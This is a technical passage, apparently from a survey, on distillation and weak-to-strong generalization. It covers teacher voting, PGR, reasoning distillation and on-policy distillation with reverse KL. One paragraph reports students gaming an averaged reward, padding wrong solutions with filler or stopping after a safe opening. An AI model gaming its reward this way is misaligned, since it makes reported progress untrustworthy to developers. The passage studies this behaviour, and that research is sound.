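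Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the first model's estimated chance of winning by an average of about 2 percentage points per position, but by more than 5 in some. This fits the idea that weaker players often play reasonably well until they make a serious mistake at a key moment. Different players make different mistakes, so the good move can still be the most common one.

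Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, while a 1500-rated player doesn't resemble a 2000-rated one in the same way. In common positions, the moves in the 1500 dataset were less varied than those in the other two, but three datasets are too few to establish the explanation. After the opening, nearly every position occurs only once in the data, so the model can't take a literal vote and has to pool what players did in similar positions. The researchers also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can find ideas its teachers couldn't.

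### When the teachers share a mistake

Voting works only if the teachers' errors differ. Suppose several teachers answer the same yes-or-no questions, each is right 60% of the time, and the student learns exactly how many give each answer. In the third column below, the teachers' mistakes are independent. In the last column, the teachers are right 90% of the time on 60% of the questions, but a shared misconception makes them right only 15% of the time on the other 40%, so their overall accuracy is still 60%.

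| Number of teachers | Student at temperature 1 | Student near temperature 0, independent mistakes | Student near temperature 0, shared misconception |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60% | 68% | 61% |
| 101 | 60% | 98% | 60% |

Adding more teachers makes the student nearly perfect if their mistakes are independent. If the teachers share a misconception, the student gets the easy questions right but loses the occasional correct answers on questions the misconception affects. Voting among five teachers lowers the student's accuracy on those questions from 15% to 3%, and voting among 101 lowers it almost to zero. A low temperature would therefore make the student more consistently repeat the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

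### Specialists and combined knowledge

Teachers who share misconceptions can still produce a better student if they mostly write about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. Each scores 60% on a test split evenly between the two subjects. If the lawyer writes 80% of the text about law and the cryptographer writes 80% of the text about cryptography, a student that imitates them perfectly scores $0.8\times90\%+0.2\times30\%=78\%$, even at temperature 1. The student beats both teachers but only matches the average accuracy of its training text.

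Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, call this skill selection, and they call the removal of scattered errors skill denoising. For two experts $a$ and $b$, they prove that a student can beat both at temperature 1 only if

$$\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\big(r_a(x)-r_b(x)\big)\big(g_a(x)-g_b(x)\big)\Big]>0,$$

where $r_a(x)$ is expert $a$'s expected reward on question $x$ and $g_a(x)$ is the share of the text about $x$ that $a$ wrote. In other words, the better expert on a question has to tend to write more about it. In the example, the expression equals $0.6\times0.6=0.36$. If both people wrote equally about both subjects, it would be zero and the student would score 60%.

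The third kind in the taxonomy, skill generalization, involves questions that no single teacher can answer. One teacher may know the town where a composer was born, and another may know which country that town is in. A student that learns both facts could name the composer's country of birth.

To compare the three, Abreu and colleagues built a large network of facts about fictional people and places. Simulated experts, each with some true and some false beliefs, wrote the training text. In the first test, 100 experts made independent errors, and each knew only 20% of the facts. A GPT-2 student trained on their text answered more than 80% of the questions correctly at temperature 0, but was only about as accurate as the experts at temperature 1. In the selection test, each expert knew 1% or 10% of the facts. Students still became almost perfectly accurate when there were enough experts and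 the experts wrote mainly about their own areas.

Combining facts was harder. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters learned nearly all the individual facts but answered only 34% of the questions that required joining two experts' knowledge. Shortcuts, such as guessing the most common answer of the right type, scored 20%. When the model wrote out the intermediate fact, it scored more than 60%, because each step then needed only one fact that some expert had stated. None of the three kinds includes discovering a skill that no teacher had even in part.

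### Knowledge the student already has

A pretrained student may know how to do a task better than its teacher does. In that case, the teacher's labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI, with a small model standing in for human supervisors. The experiment had three steps:

1. Fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
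2. Fine-tune a large pretrained model on the small model's labels, mistakes included.
3. Fine-tune another copy of the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it could do.

The second step, plain SFT on weak labels, is the baseline. The researchers scored it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student trained on weak labels}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels}-\text{weak teacher}}.$$

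If the teacher scores 70%, its student 75%, and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is $5/20=25\%$. A PGR of zero means the student only matches its teacher. Later studies such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) use the same steps and metric. PGR can mislead when the gap between the teacher and the copy is small. If the gap is two points, a one-point change in the student's score moves PGR by 50 percentage points.

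Burns and colleagues used models of very different sizes from the GPT-4 family. Students almost always outperformed their teachers, but the margin depended on the task.

| Task | Gap recovered by plain SFT on weak labels | Method that helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language classification datasets | More than 20% even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students | A loss that encourages confidence in the student's own predictions |
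| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest teachers, and sometimes above 40% when teacher and student were closer in size | Passing labels through models of intermediate size |
| Predicting human preferences between ChatGPT responses | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Further training on the task's text without labels |

The confidence loss lets the student keep a confident answer that differs from its teacher's. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. It helped less, or hurt performance, when the two models were close in size. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later tried a range of methods and found possible signs of consistent improvement only with a version of this loss.

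Burns and colleagues were cautious about what their 2023 results imply for people supervising stronger models. A large model learns a great deal about human mistakes from human text but has little reason to have learned how a small model makes mistakes, so human errors may be easier for it to imitate. During pretraining, the large models had also seen people perform these tasks well, but they will have no such examples for tasks that nobody can do. The weakest result is also a concern because it was in predicting human preferences, which is what developers train reward models to do.

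### How long the advantage lasts

With unlimited data from the weak teacher, plain SFT would teach the student to copy it perfectly, and the PGR would be zero. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this copying when the student was much larger than its teacher. The student's accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points on the language tasks, but finding it requires correct labels. Larger students repeated fewer of the teacher's mistakes than smaller ones did, although they had more capacity to learn them.

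Theoretical work from 2026 suggests that the student's pretraining decides whether it can gain this advantage at all. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a simplified student that has to find one relevant direction among many possible features. Starting from random weights, it fails even with correct labels. If pretraining has already placed it close enough to the right direction, its expected error after $T$ training steps is at most about

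$$c^{T}D_0+\big(1-c^{T}\big)D_\infty,$$

where $c$ is slightly below 1. $D_0$ is the largest error the student can start with, and $D_\infty$ is the level at which the bound settles. $D_\infty$ is smaller than $D_0$ but includes a term that grows with the square of the teacher's systematic bias. Training therefore helps at first and then stops helping. In simulations, very long training slowly moved the student's error back towards the teacher's.

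The researchers also took 154 checkpoints from the pretraining of Pythia-6.9B and 317 from that of OLMo-7B, and trained them on a smaller model's preference labels. The earliest Pythia checkpoints did not outperform their teacher, but later ones did, and the results then levelled off. A student's success closely tracked how easily a simple linear classifier could read the relevant concept from its internal representations. These results are stronger evidence about language models than the theory is, because the theory replaces pretraining with a much simpler statistical procedure.

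*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves a related result for small networks. Pretraining gives the student a small group of directions that contains the right feature, but doesn't identify which direction it is. The weak teacher's outputs are enough to identify it, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of that group instead of the much larger number of input dimensions. The teacher's error still limits how precisely the student can find the direction.

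Not all of the teacher's errors reach the student. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, consider a student that learns the best fit it can express using a fixed set of features. The teacher's error then splits into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that the student can express and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that it can't:

$$\text{teacher's error}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2,\qquad \text{student's error}=\|e_{\text{in}}\|^2+A.$$

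$A$ is the error the student would have even with correct labels. The student beats its teacher when $\|e_{\text{out}}\|^2$ is larger than $A$. In one example, two groups of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The most accurate teacher may therefore not produce the best student. Unlabelled examples aren't always enough to identify the teacher that does, but a modest number of correct labels can be.

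*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) offers one explanation for how a student that scores 60% could reach 75% by learning from a teacher that scores 70%. The paper attributes the gain to differences in the two models' knowledge. Training can add some of the teacher's knowledge to the student's without passing on every error.

A student can filter out its teacher's errors even if it has no more capacity than the teacher. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study two linear models of equal capacity, both trained until they fit their data exactly. The teacher learns from noisy labels, and the student learns only from the teacher's predictions. The student can still do better than the teacher if it sees the right number of examples, and in some cases two separate ranges work. With too few examples,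 the student doesn't get enough useful signal. With too many, it can reproduce the teacher's noise, so developers may make a student worse by adding more data from a weak teacher.

### Weak teachers of reasoning

A teacher that writes out its reasoning can improve a student that is already better at mathematics. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen models on solutions written by smaller, RL-trained Qwen models, some with only 0.5 billion parameters. Each teacher wrote one solution to every training problem. The table shows results for a 7-billion-parameter student with a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

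| Model | MATH500 | Average of five tests |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 59.0% | 30.9% |
| Student before training | 60.2% | 30.7% |
| Student, all of the teacher's solutions | 71.2% | 45.6% |
| Student, correct solutions only | 79.0% | 50.8% |
| Student, incorrect solutions only | 70.2% | 43.8% |

Training on the correct solutions brought the student close to the 80.2% that the same model reached on MATH500 with RL. It took about 1/25 as much training time as RL, not counting the RL that produced the teacher.

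Even incorrect solutions helped, which suggests that the student mainly learned to reason at length and used its existing knowledge of mathematics. This agrees with the earlier ten-example experiment, where wrong final answers hardly mattered. How a teacher reasoned also mattered more than its size. The 7-billion-parameter student scored 71.2% on MATH500 after learning from the small reasoning model, but 67.2% after learning from a 32-billion-parameter model without RL training.

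Part of the gain probably came just from the student learning to give usable answers. Before training, it scored 14.1% on GPQA, below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. SFT would fix that whether or not the teacher's reasoning was good.

A teacher can also be too weak. The 0.5-billion-parameter teacher scored 32.2% on MATH500, and training on all its solutions lowered the student's score from 60.2% to 52.0%. When Yuan and colleagues used the answer key to keep only the correct solutions, the student reached 69.2%.

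### Using the student as the next teacher

If a student outperforms its teacher, developers can use the student to label data for a still stronger one. Burns and colleagues tried this on chess puzzles, with two models of intermediate size between the weakest model and the final student. The final student did better than one trained directly on the weakest model's labels, especially when the final student was much larger than the weakest model. Uzunoğlu and colleagues, who selected labels with their trust filter, also got larger gains from a chain of students than from a single step.

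A chain still needs outside information. Without hints, STaR stopped improving once the model could solve no new training problems, because the answer key had no new solutions to select. Some forms of on-policy distillation try to exceed the teacher by extrapolating the reward implied by its probabilities, but a chain based on SFT has only the labels and each student's existing knowledge. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, chaining improved results only slightly on the language tasks and not at all on predicting human preferences.

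## On-policy distillation: the teacher grades text the student wrote

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models by correcting the student in situations it has reached itself. The student writes a response, and the teacher scores each token.

Two papers from 2023 introduced the method in its modern form. GKD, by Agarwal and colleagues, trained students on their own text with several different loss functions. MiniLLM, by Gu and colleagues, used the reverse KL divergence, which has since become the usual choice. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, from October 2025, describes a simple version that repeats four steps:

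1. The student writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The teacher reads each response and outputs the probability it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. The software rewards each token by the logarithm of the teacher's probability minus the logarithm of the student's.
4. An RL update makes tokens with a positive reward more likely and tokens with a negative reward less likely.

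On-policy distillation needs no answer key or separate reward model. The teacher only has to read the student's text, which takes much less time than writing, and it can score a response the student hasn't finished. But developers need the teacher's token probabilities, which rules out most closed models as teachers.

In one of Thinking Machines Lab's examples, the student has to say how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan, and it treats the problem as pure arithmetic. The teacher penalizes the tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning most heavily. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because it follows predictably from the text before it.

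### Forward and reverse KL

With $p$ for the teacher and $q$ for the student, the reverse KL is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln\frac{q(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right].$$

Each term in the sum is the negative of a token's reward. The average is over text the student writes, whereas the forward KL that SFT minimises is an average over the teacher's text.

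Suppose only two tokens are possible after "The capital of Tanzania is".

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Reward if the student writes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dodoma" | 90% | 50% | $\ln(0.9/0.5)=0.59$ |
| "Dar" | 10% | 50% | $\ln(0.1/0.5)=-1.61$ |

The student writes each token half the time, so the reverse KL is $-(0.5\times0.59-0.5\times1.61)=0.51$. The forward KL is 0.37. Both divergences and both rewards are zero when the student also gives "Dodoma" 90% and "Dar" 10%. The student is still trained to match the teacher, including its 10% chance of starting a wrong answer.

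Forward and reverse KL lead to different students when the student can't copy the teacher. Suppose the student can't tell two minor poets apart, and for each poet the teacher gives the right birth year 89% of the time, the other poet's year 1% of the time, and "I'm not sure" 10% of the time. A student that minimises the forward KL gives each year 45% of the time and "I'm not sure" 10% of the time. A student that minimises the reverse KL gives each year about 33% of the time and "I'm not sure" about 35% of the time. The reverse KL heavily penalises a year the teacher hardly ever gives for that poet, but it penalises "I'm not sure" much less because the teacher gives that answer 10% of the time for both poets. Researchers call this behaviour mode-seeking.

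The reverse KL also penalises a student more than the SFT loss does for behaviour the teacher almost never shows. If an otherwise perfect student behaves this way once in a thousand responses, its SFT loss rises by only 0.001. If the teacher would do the same once in a billion responses, the reverse KL is about 0.013. However, the teacher can penalise the behaviour only if the student produces it during training.

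Mode-seeking can make later RL harder. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats the direction of the KL and the source of the training text as separate choices, since developers can also use the forward KL on student-written text. In its experiments, the reverse KL gave higher accuracy but less varied answers. One student trained on its own text with the reverse KL reached about 45% on MATH500, then fell to about 36% during RL. With the forward KL, the student started RL at about 40% and rose to about 45%.

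### How much it saves

The Qwen team's results did much to popularise on-policy distillation. According to Thinking Machines Lab's summary, the team's Qwen3 technical report compares two ways of continuing training after SFT on a teacher's responses.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| SFT, then RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
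| SFT, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results in a tenth of the time, but the comparison assumes that a good teacher already exists and so leaves out the cost of training one.

Thinking Machines Lab tried to reproduce the result with Qwen3-8B-Base. SFT on 400,000 examples from the OpenThoughts project brought the model to 60% on AIME 2024, and about 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised its score to 70%. The company estimates that reaching 70% with more SFT would take 9 times as much computation as on-policy distillation if the training examples already existed, or 30 times as much if the teacher had to write them.

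Those ratios depend on a projection, because Thinking Machines Lab extrapolated the SFT model's curve to 70% at about 2 million examples instead of training it that far. The curve might have flattened sooner, which would make SFT look even worse. On the other hand, Guha and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter student reached 69.0% with 1.2 million examples, so SFT may need less data than projected. That student started from a different base model, so this is only a rough check.

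To compare on-policy distillation with RL more directly, Thinking Machines Lab trained a copy of Qwen3-8B-Base with RL, then used it as the teacher for the original model. The student matched the teacher in fewer than 10 updates, while RL had taken 70. Training on 5,120 responses to a single mathematics problem also came close to the teacher's performance. Much of the computation in RL goes into searching for a strategy that works, while distillation only has to copy the strategy RL found.

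### Restoring lost behaviour

Thinking Machines Lab also used on-policy distillation to repair forgetting. It fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on internal company documents, in some runs mixing in the model's own answers to chat prompts. It then made the original Qwen3-8B the teacher and had the fine-tuned model respond to chat prompts unrelated to the documents.

| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
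|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| After training on documents alone | 43% | 45% |
| After training on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same mixture, then on-policy distillation | 41% | 83% |

Distillation restored most of the lost instruction-following, and the model kept its new knowledge. Its score on the documents even rose, perhaps because it became better at answering questions.

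A fixed teacher may help here because it gives the student the same target throughout training. When Thinking Machines Lab ran SFT on a model's own samples, the model's IFEval score still fell. The company suggests that any finite batch differs slightly from the model's true distribution, so each update moves the model a little, and the samples gradually become off-policy.

### Merging specialists of equal size

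Training one model with RL in one area after another can damage what it learned earlier, so labs train separate specialists and merge them. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each specialist goes through SFT and then RL, and the student learns from all of them by minimising the reverse KL on text it wrote itself.

*Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) used twelve specialists and sent each prompt to only one of them, so adding specialists didn't increase the amount of scoring. *GLM-5* (2026) uses earlier checkpoints as teachers and takes the prompts from the data used to train each one.

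*A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that DeepSeek compared the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, because scoring only the token the student wrote gives noisy updates. This took considerable engineering, and smaller projects may not need the full comparison. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, got about the same accuracy from scoring only the token the student wrote as from comparing up to 64 likely tokens.

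Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) gives scores before and after merging. Its method adds a reward for successful results to the teachers' scores.

| Test | Student before | Best teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, mathematics | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| HMMT February 2025, mathematics | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified, software repair | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
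| BrowseComp, web research | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
| Arena-Hard, creative writing | 90.1 | 90.1 | 86.2 |

The student matched or nearly matched its specialists in mathematics and programming, but it gained only a third of the available improvement in web research and became worse at creative writing. The report's claim that the method preserves the strongest teacher's performance across all domains is therefore overstated.

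SFT can also merge specialists fairly well. In *Learning beyond Teacher*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one specialist in mathematics and one in programming from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, then merged both back into the original model. They used the same number of responses for SFT as for on-policy distillation. The table also shows results with a 30-billion-parameter teacher.

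| Student and test | Teacher | Student after SFT | Student after on-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mathematics, equal-sized specialists | 46.0 | 44.3 | 46.4 |
| 4B, programming, equal-sized specialists | 61.2 | 60.8 | 60.6 |
| 4B, mathematics, larger teacher | 59.7 | 35.1 | 42.6 |
| 1.7B, mathematics, larger teacher | 59.7 | 13.5 | 23.1 |

With equal-sized specialists, the two methods were at most about two points apart. On-policy distillation had a much larger advantage when the student could not easily write what the teacher wrote. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites another study in which carefully tuned off-policy distillation matched the on-policy method. It also reports that combining its specialists' weights, before any distillation, closed 67% of the gap between the starting model and the teachers.

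### Using the student as its own teacher

The teacher can be a copy of the student with something extra in its prompt. According to Hugging Face, Cursor, which makes programming tools, trained its Composer 2.5 model this way. Cursor gave the copy a hint about the desired behaviour and trained the model, which did not see the hint, towards the copy's probabilities. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* uses a demonstration instead of a hint. The approach resembles context distillation, except that the student writes the training text.

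*PolicyAlign* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) put a safety policy in the copy's prompt. A strong outside model wrote requests that would violate the policy, and the researchers kept the ones where the policy changed the student's behaviour most. The student answered without the policy, and the copy scored the student's tokens. The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Method | Unsafe responses | Score on harmless requests | General ability |
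|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 31.5% | 94.4 | 43.8 |
| Policy in the prompt | 19.3% | 85.2 | 44.9 |
| SFT on safe demonstrations | 8.0% | 81.6 | 38.0 |
| RL with a policy-based reward model | 7.5% | 82.0 | 43.6 |
| On-policy self-distillation | 7.0% | 88.8 | 44.6 |

The self-distilled model was slightly safer than the SFT model and avoided its loss of general ability. It was also much safer than the same model with the policy in its prompt, which was roughly its teacher. The prompted model refused nearly all plain harmful requests but often complied with disguised ones. Training may have extended the prompted model's refusals from plain requests to disguised ones.

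The SFT demonstrations came from another model, so some of the lost ability may be the damage that training on another model's text usually causes. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoided this by using the student's own safe responses for SFT. Averaged over five models, on-policy self-distillation still scored 4.0 points higher on safety and 3.0 points higher on reasoning than this SFT. The researchers chose the teacher's instruction from 30 candidates by how often it turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, so a better-instructed teacher could explain part of the gain.

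Their students also resisted harmful openings better than the SFT students. With DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model, such attacks succeeded 3.6% of the time, compared with 14.3% after SFT. But three of the five students did worse than their SFT counterparts against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers.

### Why SFT usually comes first

On-policy distillation can only score what the student writes. Suppose the teacher gives the token "Dodoma" a probability of 90%. A student that gives it 20% will write it often and receive a reward of 1.5 each time. A student that gives it 0.1% would receive a reward of 6.8, but it will write the token only 1/200 as often.

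Even when the rare token appears, its probability changes little. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers*, show that one small update of size $\eta$ on a token with probability $q$ and reward $A$ changes that probability by between

$$\eta\,|A|\,q(1-q)^2\quad\text{and}\quad 2\eta\,|A|\,q(1-q)^2.$$

The lower limit is about 28 times smaller for the student that starts at 0.1% than for the one that starts at 20%. SFT doesn't have this problem because the teacher's token appears in the training text however low a probability the student assigned it.

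Li, Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model learned more from on-policy distillation with a 4-billion-parameter teacher when it first had SFT on 200,000 of the teacher's responses. Throughout training, it stayed ahead of a student that had only on-policy distillation. The SFT student also had far more training in total, so the experiment doesn't show that SFT is the best use of the extra computation.

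Zhang, Liao and colleagues propose switching to the forward KL wherever the student gives too little probability to the tokens the teacher prefers. This improved average mathematics scores by 1.4 to 2.5 points across three sizes of Qwen model, including students already trained with SFT.

### Long responses and unfamiliar prefixes

On-policy distillation trains the student on prefixes it will encounter in use, but those prefixes may be unfamiliar to the teacher. *On-Policy Distillation: Promise, Pitfalls, and Prospects* (Jiang, 2026) describes this as moving the mismatch from the student to the teacher.

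Li, Zuo and colleagues measured the effect by cutting off students' long solutions at different points and having the teacher finish them. The teacher's accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's after 1,000 tokens of student text, but only 2 points higher after 16,000. If the teacher can't finish a solution correctly, its scores for the rest of the student's text are unlikely to be useful.

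The student learned best when the researchers capped its responses at 3,000 to 7,000 tokens. With caps of 10,000 and 15,000, training became unstable in its later stages, and at 15,000 the instability began at the ends of responses and spread backwards. Liu, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here*, found a similar pattern at different lengths, with performance improving up to a cap of 9,000 tokens, levelling off around 16,000 and falling at 39,000. They raised a 7-billion-parameter student's average score by 2.6 points by adding a reward for tokens after which the teacher is more confident.

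Jiang points out a problem that would remain even with a perfect teacher. Suppose the student writes "The capital of Tanzania is Dar es Salaam" and continues with "because". The teacher may rate "Actually" as a much better next token, so training makes "because" less likely. But the teacher then scores the following token as a continuation of "because", so the student never receives the full correction. Most implementations also reward each token only for its own probability and ignore its effect on later tokens. To address this, Jiang and colleagues have the teacher rewrite the student's whole attempt before training on it, which takes more compute and makes the data less purely the student's own.

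Thinking Machines Lab calls the reverse KL "unhackable" because a low value always means that the teacher finds the behaviour likely. But *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that students exploited a version that averages rewards over each response. If a wrong solution of 100 tokens has a total reward of −20, the average is −0.2. Adding 900 tokens of filler with no reward or penalty raises the average to −0.02, though the solution is still wrong. Other students stopped after a safe opening sentence, before any step that might lower their average. Limiting the size of individual token rewards prevented both problems.

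Divergence can also be low when the student is failing. Zhang, Liao and colleagues describe students whose writing became repetitive while their predictions still largely agreed with the teacher's. Once a text starts repeating itself, both models can assign high probability to more repetition.

### When a stronger teacher doesn't help

As in SFT, the teacher's test score is a poor guide to how much the student will improve. Li, Zuo and colleagues trained DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 with each of two teachers. The first was a version of the same model with additional RL, and the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them. The second was DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which scored slightly higher than the first teacher but did not improve the student.

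The researchers then reversed the direction, using the earlier version of the RL-trained 1.5-billion-parameter model to teach the RL-trained one. This erased the gains from RL. Using the 7-billion-parameter model as the teacher lowered the student to about the same level, even though this teacher scored higher than the student had before distillation. Both teachers were DeepSeek models that had learned from the same data, and they seem to have moved the student towards the same way of reasoning.

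Wang, Wang and colleagues found an even sharper reversal. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with four teachers, and the strongest one produced the worst student, which stayed near 2% on AIME 2025. The best teacher was an RL-trained model of the student's own size. They attribute the difference to whether a teacher rewards the student's correct solutions more than its wrong ones; the strongest teacher rewarded the wrong ones more.

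That explanation doesn't fit Li, Zuo and colleagues' results. Their unsuccessful 7-billion-parameter teacher separated correct from incorrect solutions as well as the successful teacher did. They suspect that its rewards at different tokens pushed the weights in conflicting directions and partly cancelled out, but they haven't tested this. For now, a trial run is a more reliable way to tell whether a teacher will work than either explanation.

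### Performance outside the training tasks

A student can match its teacher on the training tasks without gaining all of its ability. In *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first showed this with a small model and artificial arithmetic problems. They trained the teacher with RL on problems of 11 to 14 steps. The student acquired 93–96% of the teacher's improvement over their shared starting model on problems of that length, but only 76–86% on problems of 15 to 17 steps.

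They then trained Qwen3-8B on sets of mathematics problems, using RL-trained copies of the same model as teachers. The students reached 97% of their teachers' average score on the easier tests, but on harder competition problems they scored 8.6 points below the original model. Their teachers had lost 11.4 points on the same problems. The researchers had classed tests as outside the training distribution partly because the teachers did badly on them, so some of the loss results from how they grouped the tests.

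That can't fully explain the result with Qwen3-32B as the teacher. Qwen3-32B generally did better than the student on the harder tests, yet its students still fell about 3 points below their starting level. Merged skills also didn't always work together. One student improved at both programming and reading long documents, but not at programming tasks that involved long documents. The losses disappeared when the researchers used better teachers and broader training data together.

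Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether distillation had taught their students to solve new problems. The distilled students did better than their base model with up to 64 attempts per problem, but the base model caught up as the number of attempts rose towards 1,024. Distillation had mostly helped the students find in fewer attempts the solutions that the base model could already find occasionally.

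### Reward extrapolation

Yang, Liu and colleagues tried to get past the teacher by changing the token reward. Let $p_0$ be a reference model, normally the student before training. They split the usual reward $\ln(p/q)$ into two parts and multiply the first by a factor $\lambda$:

$$\lambda\ln\frac{p}{p_0}-\ln\frac{q}{p_0}.$$

The first part measures how the teacher differs from the reference, and the second discourages the student from moving away from the reference. With $\lambda=1$ this is ordinary on-policy distillation. In general, the best student for this objective is

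$$q^*(y)\;\propto\;p(y)\left(\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}\right)^{\lambda-1}.$$

If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the student moves past the teacher in the direction RL moved the teacher. Suppose a question has one right and one wrong answer, and RL has raised the teacher's probability of giving the right one from 20% to 80%. The odds rose from 1:4 to 4:1, a factor of 16. With $\lambda=1.25$, the factor becomes $16^{1.25}=32$, so the student's odds are 8:1 and it answers correctly 89% of the time. If RL had instead raised the probability of a bad habit from 20% to 80%, the same formula would raise it to 89% in the student.

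With an RL-trained teacher of the student's own size and $\lambda=1.25$, the student averaged 48.0% on four mathematics competitions, compared with 46.0% for the teacher and 46.5% for ordinary on-policy distillation. Another 100 steps of RL raised the teacher only to 46.9%. In programming, the student scored 62.1% and the teacher 61.2%. A single student trained with both specialist teachers also beat either teacher on average. The researchers chose 1.25 after comparing several values on the same tests, which may slightly inflate the results. A value of 1.5 made training unstable.

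*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses the same setting as a baseline and describes the change as adding $0.25\ln(p/p_0)$ to the ordinary reward. That term contains no information about which answers are correct, so it helps only if training moved the teacher in a good direction but not far enough.

Extrapolation didn't make students outperform a larger teacher. With the 30-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the 4-billion-parameter student's score from 42.6% to 45.3%, still far below the teacher's 59.7%. The difference between a large teacher and a small student reflects their size and earlier training as well as the teacher's RL. In tests with a 4-billion-parameter teacher and a 1.7-billion-parameter student, using the teacher's own pre-RL version as the reference improved the results, but outside developers often can't access that version.
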